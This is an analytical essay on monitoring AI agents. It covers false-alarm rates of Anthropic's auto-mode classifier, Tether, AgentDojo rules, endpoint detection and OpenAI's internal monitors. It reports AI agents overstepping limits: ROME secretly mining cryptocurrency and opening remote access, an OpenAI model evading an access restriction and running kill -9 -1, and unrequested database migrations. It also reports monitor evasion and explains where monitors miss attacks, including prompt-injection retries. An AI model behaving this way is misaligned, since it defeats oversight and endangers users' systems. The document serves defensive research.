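*Anomaly Detection Beyond the Research Setting* reports Sæmundsson's interviews with staff at a financial institution and an internet provider, almost three decades after Denning's 1987 paper. Both monitored network traffic, not shell commands, and two organisations are too few to show what is typical. The interviews are still useful because they describe what happened after the experiments ended.

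The internet provider had given up on models that looked promising in research papers, in one case after more than a year of tuning. It succeeded only with narrow targets, such as traffic of one type on one port. Normal activity differed even between similar customers, such as two universities in the same country. Sæmundsson points out that such a narrow scope seems to defeat the purpose of looking for unknown attacks.

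At least early on, staff at the financial institution worried less about false alarms than the research literature would suggest. They expected many at first and thought investigating them would teach them about their network. Some anomalies were useful to find even though they were not outside attacks. Staff traced one group to a faulty router, and a simple search for extreme values revealed port scans by employees.

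False alarms are also less of a burden if people can investigate them quickly. Better tools at the internet provider cut the time for some alerts from two hours to two or three minutes. For 50 such alerts a day, that reduces the work from 100 hours to about two.

Sæmundsson doubts that either organisation could have told whether its false alarms came from a poor model or from a change in normal activity. A poor model needs replacing, while a change in normal activity calls for retraining on recent data. For shell commands, analysts could record whether each false alarm was a model error or new legitimate work. Cisco's labels separated benign obfuscated commands from commands that were not obfuscated, but did not record whether the work was new.

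## What monitors of AI agents report

A shell history doesn't record why a command such as `pg_dump` was run, but the software that runs an AI agent has usually stored the instruction that led to it. The best-documented agent monitors compare each command with the user's request or a written policy. Most keep no profile of past activity, so the commands they flag are not strictly outliers. Their figures still show how often an agent's legitimate work sets off an alarm, and what triggered some of the genuine alarms.

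The word "attack" describes an agent's dangerous actions less well than an intruder's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), about its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, or misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads (*prompt injection*). Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

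Only prompt injection needs an outside attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempted migrations against a production database by an agent that was trying to help but went further than the user intended. An alarm about an agent can therefore come from an attack, new administrative work, or well-meant work that nobody authorised.

### Judging a command against the request

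When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a language model makes most of these decisions. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the command, it reasons about the same input at more length before making the final decision. It works from a list of more than twenty dangerous kinds of action and a few exceptions, and treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

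The monitor checks whether the user's request covers a command and does not directly check whether the command is new. A first database migration should pass if the user asked for it, and a command that the user runs every day can still be blocked if the current request did not cover it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first row of the table gives the false-alarm rate, and the other two rows give the share of dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

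| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents: false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 across 10,000 harmless calls, but about nine of the 52 overreaching actions go undetected. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

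Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the false-alarm rate comes from its own staff. It does not say how many of the 10,000 calls were system administration, or how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. Software developers at an AI company probably run a different mix of commands from people who administer a hospital's servers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. So even with the request available, it is still hard to determine whether the user authorised the action, as in the migration example.

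Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This suggests that the stored instruction helps the monitor identify requested actions, although Anthropic gives no rates for the comparison. Adding the agent's explanations and the tools' output worsened the results on overreaching actions.

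A false alarm causes less trouble here than in a security office. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### How people respond to prompts

Claude Code's permission prompt works like an alarm, and many of the commands that trigger it are harmless. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. In August, when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, it put the figure at 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic thinks most of the commands probably were safe, but suspects that many people were approving them without reading. Users do not approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

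To separate the two explanations, Anthropic had a research vendor run a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who stopped the command | Sessions | Share |
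|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The auto mode classifier, given the same command | 937 | 89% |
| The classifier only | 800 | 76% |
| The tester only | 6 | 0.6% |

This study comes close to the experiment on tolerance of false alarms that Axelsson could not find. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later responses. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may well be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful to bring 13.6% anywhere near 89%.

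The study measured only detection. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. The August report doesn't include a new one. Between the two reports, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is unclear whether the 0.4% false-alarm rate from March still holds after these changes.

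The closest thing to a newer figure comes from Gusto, a customer that sells payroll software, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one denial. This figure does not show whether the denials were correct, although Anthropic takes it as evidence that auto mode does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks". False alarms alone could produce it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call and independent errors, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

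Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode and may use each for different work, so this gap is weaker evidence than the controlled study. In both modes, more than nine in ten flagged sessions contained no serious harm of this kind, though some of these may have contained milder harm or serious harm that the user had explicitly requested.

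### Alarms on honest runs

Benchmarks make false alarms easier to count, because their designers know which runs contain no attack. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, replayed 1,590 honest runs by agents on Linux machines. Their monitor, also called Tether, executes each command in a disposable layer over the file system and traces its system calls to infer which files it read, copied or sent. The monitor then applies a written policy to determine whether the command's changes may take effect. Unlike stide, it has no list of normal call sequences.

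Tether raised an alarm on 74 of the honest runs, or 4.7%:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file although the task had not asked for it. Some of these edits were to `/etc/passwd`, the list of a machine's accounts, and came from installing a package or testing permissions.
- In 7 runs, it contacted an outside machine that the task had not declared.
- In 17 runs, it read files marked secret or sensitive, for instance by running `grep -r` over the whole disk.

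`grep -r` searches every file below a given folder for text. When run from the top of the disk, it opens files containing secrets, even if the agent is only looking for one line in an ordinary configuration file. System calls show that a program read a file, but not which of its contents reached the agent. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls. Tether treats the agent as having received the secrets and blocks what it does next.

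They defend the other 57 alarms as correct, since the task had not requested those actions. The missing printer connection in the `lpr` experiments raised a similar issue. Installing a package that edits the account list is among the clearest examples of new administrative work in these benchmarks. The false alarm rate is 1.1% (17 runs with plain errors) if the 57 alarms count as useful notices about unrequested side effects, and 4.7% if they count as interruptions to honest work.

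To get this figure, Sistla and colleagues used one set of rules throughout, but they read each task's description to decide which paths and outside machines that task could use. A company would have to do the same for its own work. The 1,590 runs also exclude any that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block or refer to the user but does not track in detail. The runs therefore could not have included a `pg_dump` migration.

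Sistla and colleagues applied an open-source version of auto mode to the same runs, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy and each task's permissions written into its instructions. The table shows the share of honest runs on which each monitor raised an alarm.

| Monitor | System administration, 218 runs | Software engineering, 1,372 runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 2.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
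| Auto mode, default rules | 35.3% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 14.7% | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The 9.7% is a share of runs and Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of calls, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The first two columns show that auto mode, with its default rules, raised alarms on honest administration about six times as often as on honest software engineering. Sistla and colleagues say that its false alarms came mainly from blocking file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. A likely reason is that auto mode by default trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, while administrators mostly change things outside a repository. Anthropic expects customers to tell the classifier which other systems they trust, and the lower rates in the last row suggest that this helps.

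These results for a competing product come from a team largely at Google and Google DeepMind, and the two benchmarks differ in more than the type of work. Tether did slightly better on administration than on software engineering. Even so, the 35.3% is a reason not to apply a false-alarm rate from programmers' sessions to administrators' sessions.

### When paying bills is the job

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work such as paying bills, booking travel and sending messages. The agents use ready-made tools instead of a shell. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval earlier in the record before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection,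 moving money, sending data out or changing settings.

At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 honest runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o (29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%). Across the 22 models in the benchmark's records, the rate ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. The rate again varied more by kind of work than by model. The rules fired on 79.2% of honest runs on banking tasks and 11.1% of those on travel tasks.

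The main cause is that each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, after which the agent works alone. The user never gets a chance to approve a proposed payment, so the rules flag every payment, legitimate or not. They also flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, largely for the same reason.

Other agent records do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The rules might raise far fewer false alarms on such data, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks to test them on.

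For AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues tried checking the account's history instead. A refined banking rule fires only if the payee is not a sender or recipient in the account data the agent has already retrieved. A similar email rule fires only if a recipient is missing from the contacts and calendar entries seen so far.

| Rule | Honest runs flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 44.0% | 79.2% |
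| Transfer to an unfamiliar payee | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Any email or other export | 15.2% | 42.5% |
| Email to an unfamiliar recipient | 10.9% | 39.2% |

These two refined rules are small anomaly detectors. The payees already on record are the profile, and a new payee is a foreign symbol. Novelty helps to identify attacks, since the payee rule is 2.9 times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on an honest run, compared with 1.8 times for the rule that flags every transfer. But the 24% that remains consists entirely of honest runs in which the agent paid somebody who was not in the data it had looked up, because the rule cannot distinguish a new supplier's account from a thief's.

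The banking percentages come from only 25 honest runs, so the refinement removed just five false alarms. Across all the models, it stopped flagging 75 of 700 honest banking runs and flagged no new ones, which is stronger evidence that the improvement is real. The researchers consider the 29.3% suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but too high for blocking actions automatically.

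### Coding agents on monitored computers

Many companies already run endpoint detection products on employees' computers. These products watch what programs do and apply rules that analysts wrote with human intruders in mind, but they have no access to an AI agent's instructions. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* uses seven days of data from June 2026 to examine how coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off such rules on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) writes that the agents "are not malicious", and on these machines the activity that triggered a rule was often a developer's assistant doing ordinary work.

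*AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the analysis, says that access to stored passwords and other credentials made up 56.2% of the blocked activity, and running suspicious programs or commands 28.8%. Of the credential alarms, 42.6% came from programs' requests for Windows to decrypt data saved by a web browser. Password-stealing software makes these requests, but so do innocent sources such as GStack, a set of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing function unlocks the user's saved browser data.

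Other cases in the report look even more like routine administration. Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official website with `certutil`, a Windows program for managing certificates that intruders also use for downloads. Cursor ran a script that wrote to the startup folder, whose programs run whenever the user logs in. Both set off rules that had long been good indicators of an intruder.

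The percentages describe the mix of alarms but don't measure how often an agent causes one. An agent that goes a month between alarms could have the same breakdown as one that causes ten a day.

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) gives a figure closer to precision. It reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685%, to nearly eight times as many, between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. Capstone Technologies Group's *Enterprise AI Adoption Reshapes SOC Detection for Claude, Codex and Cursor* names the security vendor Intezer as the source of these figures.

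This comes closer than the other endpoint reports to showing how often an alarm about an agent is real, but Intezer sells software that sorts alerts, so it benefits if companies believe that most alerts are noise. "AI-related" may also cover much more than commands. A genuine risk need not be an attack, since an agent that leaves a password in a public file creates a risk even if nobody has exploited it. The share of alerts that involved an actual attacker could therefore be much lower than 5.8%.

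Analysts often investigate such an alert by checking which program started the suspicious command, but this doesn't help when the program is a coding agent. Elastic, a security software company, points out that a coding agent is a signed product from a known vendor that runs all day on developers' laptops. The agent looks trustworthy, while the commands run under it can look like a serious intrusion. In Elastic's example, shells under Claude Code on a Mac opened a tunnel to the outside and installed a program that would start automatically at login. A developer who wants to show a colleague a half-finished website might ask for something quite similar.

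Sophos suggests adjusting the rules to account for the parent program, the folder the agent is working in and the reputation of the site it downloads from. According to 葉's report, Sophos advises against relaxing the rules on credentials, because an agent's involvement does not make it safe to decrypt saved passwords.

Separate rules for agents require a way to recognise agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether behaviour alone is enough, using 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 benign workloads on one Windows workstation. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but `npm install`, which downloads and installs software packages, and an administrator's automation script do the same. Two rules based on this behaviour flagged every benign program that had the same structure as an agent. The paper's own detector, which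 also checks whether the remote service belongs to an AI provider, flagged none of them. The test was small, but the result makes sense because an agent at a shell largely does what administrators' scripts have always done.

### A firewall alarm at Alibaba

At least one alarm that an agent set off was genuine. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) describes ROME, a model that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training to work as an agent. The research paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first sign of trouble came from security alerts rather than the training data. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. The violations included traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach machines on the internal network.

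The researchers first treated the firewall violations as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In one case it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine, and it had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks had instructed it to do either.

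The alerts therefore showed that something was wrong, but the record of the agent's commands was needed to identify the problem. The firewall detected policy violations, so the incident is not direct evidence that scoring commands by how unusual they are would catch attacks, although mining software on a training server would presumably have been unusual too. The paper does not report how many other alerts the firewall raised over that period, and a single confirmed case cannot show how often such alerts are genuine.

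### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published counts on a far larger scale. In March 2026 it described using a language model to monitor its employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (full records of one agent's run). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

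If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, fewer than one trajectory in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. This rate is not a false-alarm rate, because the count does not separate real misbehaviour from errors among the alerts that remain after removing the tests. The count also excludes anything the monitor rated below moderate.

OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is reassuring about behaviour that people notice, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour they would not notice, because employees could not have reported it.

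The absence of severe alerts applies to the models in use at the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a newer model, built to work alone for long periods, took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access to it. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. It got round a restriction on outside access and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark it was working on told participants to do so. Submitting code to GitHub was a violation because of the instruction. Coding agents routinely do this, so a profile of past activity would probably accept that step.

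Another incident resembles an emergency repair. Many of the model's search processes had stuck, and every shell command was hanging. The model then ran `kill -9 -1`, a command to end every process the account is allowed to end, but it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI classes this as a low-severity example of misaligned behaviour. An administrator in a hurry might have run the same command on their own machine, but on a shared machine it could have destroyed other people's work.

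Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the model's whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then checks what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either version.

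## Which of the old problems carry over to AI agents

Some difficulties of anomaly detection come from arithmetic and apply to any monitored system, but those that come from the way people work weaken or change when the user is an AI agent.

### Base rates apply unchanged

Anthropic measured auto mode's false-alarm rate at 0.4% per action and its detection rate at 83% on real overreaching actions. There is no comparable measurement of how many actions are dangerous, so the base rates in the table are assumptions.

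| Dangerous actions | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 482 |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 200, but if only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, 98% of alarms are still false. The test contained only 52 overreaching actions, so the detection rate is uncertain, but this makes little difference here. Precision at that base rate stays between 1.7% and 2.2% for any detection rate between 70% and 91%.

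The false-alarm rate matters far more. If it were six times as high for administrative work (2.4%), in line with Sistla and colleagues' comparison of whole runs, precision would fall from 17% to 3%, assuming one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

Published tests of agent monitors tend to hide how many false alarms the monitors would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated the precision of their own detectors assuming that 2% of sessions are attacked. One detector, which used the names of the tools an agent called and features such as the number of calls, had an AUC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one at that rate.

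That detector's precision also depended on which harmless sessions it judged. It was 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Precision at a site in the middle of a migration would presumably be closer to 3.9%.

Dangerous actions may be more common among agents than intrusions are among people, because dangerous actions include well-meant overreach. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection of transcripts. The base-rate problem affects this estimate too, because if the judges wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, about half of the 1.9% would be errors. Even if overreach is common and more alarms are therefore correct, few of those alarms may involve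 an attacker.

### Counting sessions instead of actions

If a monitor scores 200 harmless actions in a session, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the session has a 55% chance of at least one. But the false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that misinterprets the user's request will probably block every command that depends on it, and an agent that tries a variant of a blocked command may be wrongly blocked again. The evidence that agents' false alarms cluster in this way is indirect. False-alarm rates differ greatly between kinds of work, so some sessions must get far more false alarms than others.

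Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and no session contains more than one. One session in 50 then contains a dangerous action. Honest sessions average 0.8 false alarms each, but these can be spread out or concentrated:

| False alarms occur | Honest sessions with an alarm | Dangerous sessions with an alarm | Precision per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 55% | 92% | 3% |
| In bursts of ten | 8% | 84% | 18% |

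Precision per action is about 2% in both cases. A company that reviews whole sessions could therefore have a much easier job than that figure suggests, but only if its false alarms cluster in a few sessions. It can check whether they do in its own logs.

### Profiles are weaker for general-purpose agents

A person's command history reflects their job and habits, but an agent's commands depend mainly on its current task, so the same agent may test a website in the morning and repair a mail server in the afternoon. A profile of past commands would therefore probably flag more legitimate work by agents than by people, although no study seems to have compared the two directly.

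A separate profile for each kind of work may not help much. Chen and colleagues tested agents on coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance, and found that taking the workload into account improved detection only modestly.

New tools can cause many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained a neural network on sequences of tool calls, then hid the tools' names in the test data so every tool looked new. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, although the sessions were otherwise the same. The network had a placeholder for unknown tools, but no training session contained one, so the network never learned a useful value for it. The untrained value happened to push harmless sessions towards "attack". Unseen commands also had an accidental effect in the naive Bayes masquerade detector, but there they made a block look more like the owner's.

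Training can fix part of this. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new. But the AUC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 when every tool was new. The network no longer treated new tools as signs of an attack, but it also had less information for recognising real attacks.

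System calls don't remove the difficulty of telling attacks from legitimate work either. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some of which contained attacks. The system-call features that best identified attacks had the same median values in benign and malicious sessions, and the two groups differed only in roughly the most extreme tenth of values. Large legitimate jobs such as migrations would probably fall in that range too.

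Profiles should work better for an agent with a single job, much as they did for `lpr`. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns which groups of steps stay stable across an agent's runs and what conditions they normally satisfy. On a benchmark with a clinic-triage agent and a procurement agent, it detected anomalies better than general language models. A company that monitors both single-job and general-purpose agents may therefore want to profile only the single-job ones.

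### A model update can shift every agent at once

People change their habits at different times, but if a company's agents all use the same model, an update can change the behaviour of all of them on the same day. Suppose the agents run 1,000 sessions a day, of which a detector normally flags 20. After an update, the agents search files with `rg` instead of `grep` in 300 sessions. If `rg` is new to the profile and triggers an alarm, the detector flags at least 300 sessions that day, and an intruder's session is easy to overlook among them.

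The company may not know that the model has been updated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks showed that undisclosed changes were widespread. For one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes in a total of 4.1 years of tracking across its services, or 2.2 per service per year. There was no independent record to confirm them, and a change in a model's output probabilities may not affect the commands it writes.

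*Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that an old baseline can give false alarms or false assurance after the model is updated. It proposes suspending the agent until someone has built and validated a new baseline, but it does not measure how much damage an update does.

In the closest measurement, detection became only slightly worse after a mild change to the agent. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored customer-service agents by how far their internal activations lay from those in successful runs. They then raised the agent's sampling temperature, which made its choices more random. With the old reference runs, the AUC for detecting failed runs fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Building the reference from new successful runs brought it back to 0.814. A model update could reduce detection more, and the researchers tested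 for failures rather than attacks.

New profiles may at least be quick to build. In another of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, using 21 successful runs gave an AUC of 0.842, and using only three gave 0.803. Their score requires access to the model's internals, but a score based on the text of the runs also needed few examples.

Companies can also test an agent's new behaviour before it starts work, which is hardly possible with a person. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the same requests to both versions of a system and measuring how often the outcome differs:

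$$D_{t,t+1} = P\big(g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big)$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action. If 40 of 1,000 test requests have a different outcome under the new version, $D$ is 4%, and someone can inspect those 40. The measure misses changes within one type of outcome, so a new version that copies a database with different commands would not raise $D$. Comparing the commands as well would reveal most of the new ones before they set off alarms.

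### An overreaching agent is still the same author

Masquerade detectors look for a change of author. When an agent does more than its user wanted, the same model is still writing the commands, under the same account and in the same style. *SNARE* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases. A detector that recognised an agent's style perfectly would not have flagged those commands, because the agent did write them.

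Many changes of author are also harmless. Coding agents often run under a developer's account. Canale and Soulis point out that the agents edit files, run `git` and install packages there just as the developer does. A masquerade detector that could tell developer and agent apart would raise an alarm whenever the developer handed a task to an agent or switched to another company's agent.

Planted instructions are a different case, because an outsider chooses the goal while the agent still chooses the commands. Abbasi and colleagues tested whether sessions hijacked this way can be recognised. Their detectors, trained and tested on AgentDojo, had AUCs from 0.741 to 0.996. However, the best detector's input also included the text that tools returned, and it mostly detected the planted instructions themselves. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign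 ones.

After training on another benchmark, AgentDrift, none of the same kinds of detector did better than chance on AgentDojo. Detectors can therefore learn the quirks of one benchmark without learning how hijacked agents behave in general.

Some attacks may look no different from an agent's normal behaviour. Chen and colleagues study attacks on the files where an agent keeps its memory and instructions. An instruction planted in a web page can make the agent change its memory file, which it also updates in normal work. Both updates can involve the same account, file and type of operation, so a monitor that records only these can't tell them apart.

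### Harmful commands may be unsurprising

Otsu and colleagues explicitly assume that attacks differ from normal activity in vocabulary, syntax and context, so a model trained on normal logs should assign them lower probability. Surprisal scores depend on this assumption, which may fail for agents. Language models learn from much the same manuals and code, so one model may assign high probability to another's commands even when they do harm. There seems to be no published test of this on shell commands, so it remains a hypothesis.

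Studies of prose offer some support. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the language models it used as detectors gave systematically lower perplexity to machine-written text than to human text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 30.2 on machine-written samples and 40.0 on human ones, a difference of roughly 0.4 bits per token. But the machine-written samples were harder to compress, so a compression score like the one Schonlau and colleagues tested might move in the opposite direction from perplexity.

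Lowering the threshold can compensate for lower surprisal overall, as long as harmful commands still score well above harmless ones. Suppose harmless commands typed by people average 3 bits per token and harmful ones 5. If agents' commands average 2 and 4, a lower threshold works as well as before. If they average 2 and 2.2, the score is almost useless. The prose studies don't measure this gap between harmless and harmful text.

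He, Wang and Zhang (2026) come closest to a test on commands in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 108 pairs of sessions. Both sessions in a pair begin the same way, but one then drifts into a harmful goal, such as stealing data or installing a back door, using only legitimate system tools. The predictive entropy score separated the steps of drifting sessions from those of benign ones with an AUC of 47% to 56%, close to chance.

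This result fits the hypothesis but does not test it. He and colleagues got the score by prompting a model rather than by using token probabilities, and they had no human-typed commands for comparison. They also counted every step of a drifting session as harmful, including the harmless ones before the drift, which makes any step-level score look worse. Their breakdown by attack type gives identical entropy figures for three models, which is hard to explain and is another reason for caution.

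The context given to the model may matter as much as who wrote the command. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) scores the text that tools return to an agent, with and without the user's statements and earlier results. Some anomalies show up only when the score includes that context. Similarly, `dropdb shop`, which deletes a database, might be unsurprising after a series of database commands but surprising after a request to keep the old copy.

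A model can also judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate actions either in a fresh conversation or right after producing them. When models rated code they had just written, the AUC for separating correct from incorrect code fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In another experiment, a monitor became five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. The bias was much weaker for other models' actions.

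This effect differs from a preference for predictable text, since the action stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed. It is a good reason to run a monitor in a separate conversation, even if the monitor uses the same model as the agent.

### A false alarm may cost only a retry

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 scored actions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the monitor raises about 400 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take an analyst 33 hours a day. Under auto mode, most of them should require only one retry each. Software enforces the block, so repeated false alarms don't make it less effective, whereas people tend to stop paying attention.

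This is probably the largest improvement over the classical situation. It rests on Anthropic's statement that blocked agents usually find an alternative, for which it gives no success rate. A person still has to deal with some alarms:

- **Repeated blocks.** If false alarms were independent, the three denials in a row that make auto mode call the user would occur in only about one 200-action session in 80,000. If they come in bursts, this could happen often.
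- **Unattended jobs.** If no user is available, auto mode ends the process instead, and someone later has to find out why the job stopped.
- **Reviews after the fact.** A monitor that reads completed actions cannot offer a retry. OpenAI's monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that they went to the company's safety and security teams for review.
- **Urgent repairs.** If the alternative is slower or doesn't exist, a blocked command can prolong an outage until somebody approves it.

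Retries also help an agent that is following planted instructions, because it can make three attempts before a person hears about it. If the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The monitor may well give the same result each time, which would lower this figure, but an agent that learns from each refusal could raise it.

### "Was this asked for?" instead of "is this usual?"

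Because an agent's task is written down, a monitor can check whether the user wanted an action, however unusual it is. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. One of its tests is whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed to see everything the agent had changed.

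Checking an agent's actions against the user's request seems to transfer better between settings than learned patterns do. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking with a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, while the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance there. This result may be somewhat optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

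The base-rate problem remains. The table shows AlignmentCheck's results with two different language models. Precision assumes that 2% of sessions are attacked.

| Language model | Benchmark | Harmless sessions flagged | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 17.3% | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 22.1% | 84.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 3.8% | 88.3% | 32.0% |
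| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 31.3% | 87.4% | 5.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than Llama on one benchmark and more on the other. A company would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents' work before relying on either model.

Monitors that check authorisation also misjudge what users have agreed to. Anthropic gives the example of a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The monitor may treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. It may also treat permission for one action as permission for a similar one later. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so an action that no person requested can look authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work.

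Clear limits help the agent as well as the monitor. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Without that statement, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The benchmark uses scenarios designed to bring out overreach, so 17.1% is not a base rate for everyday work.

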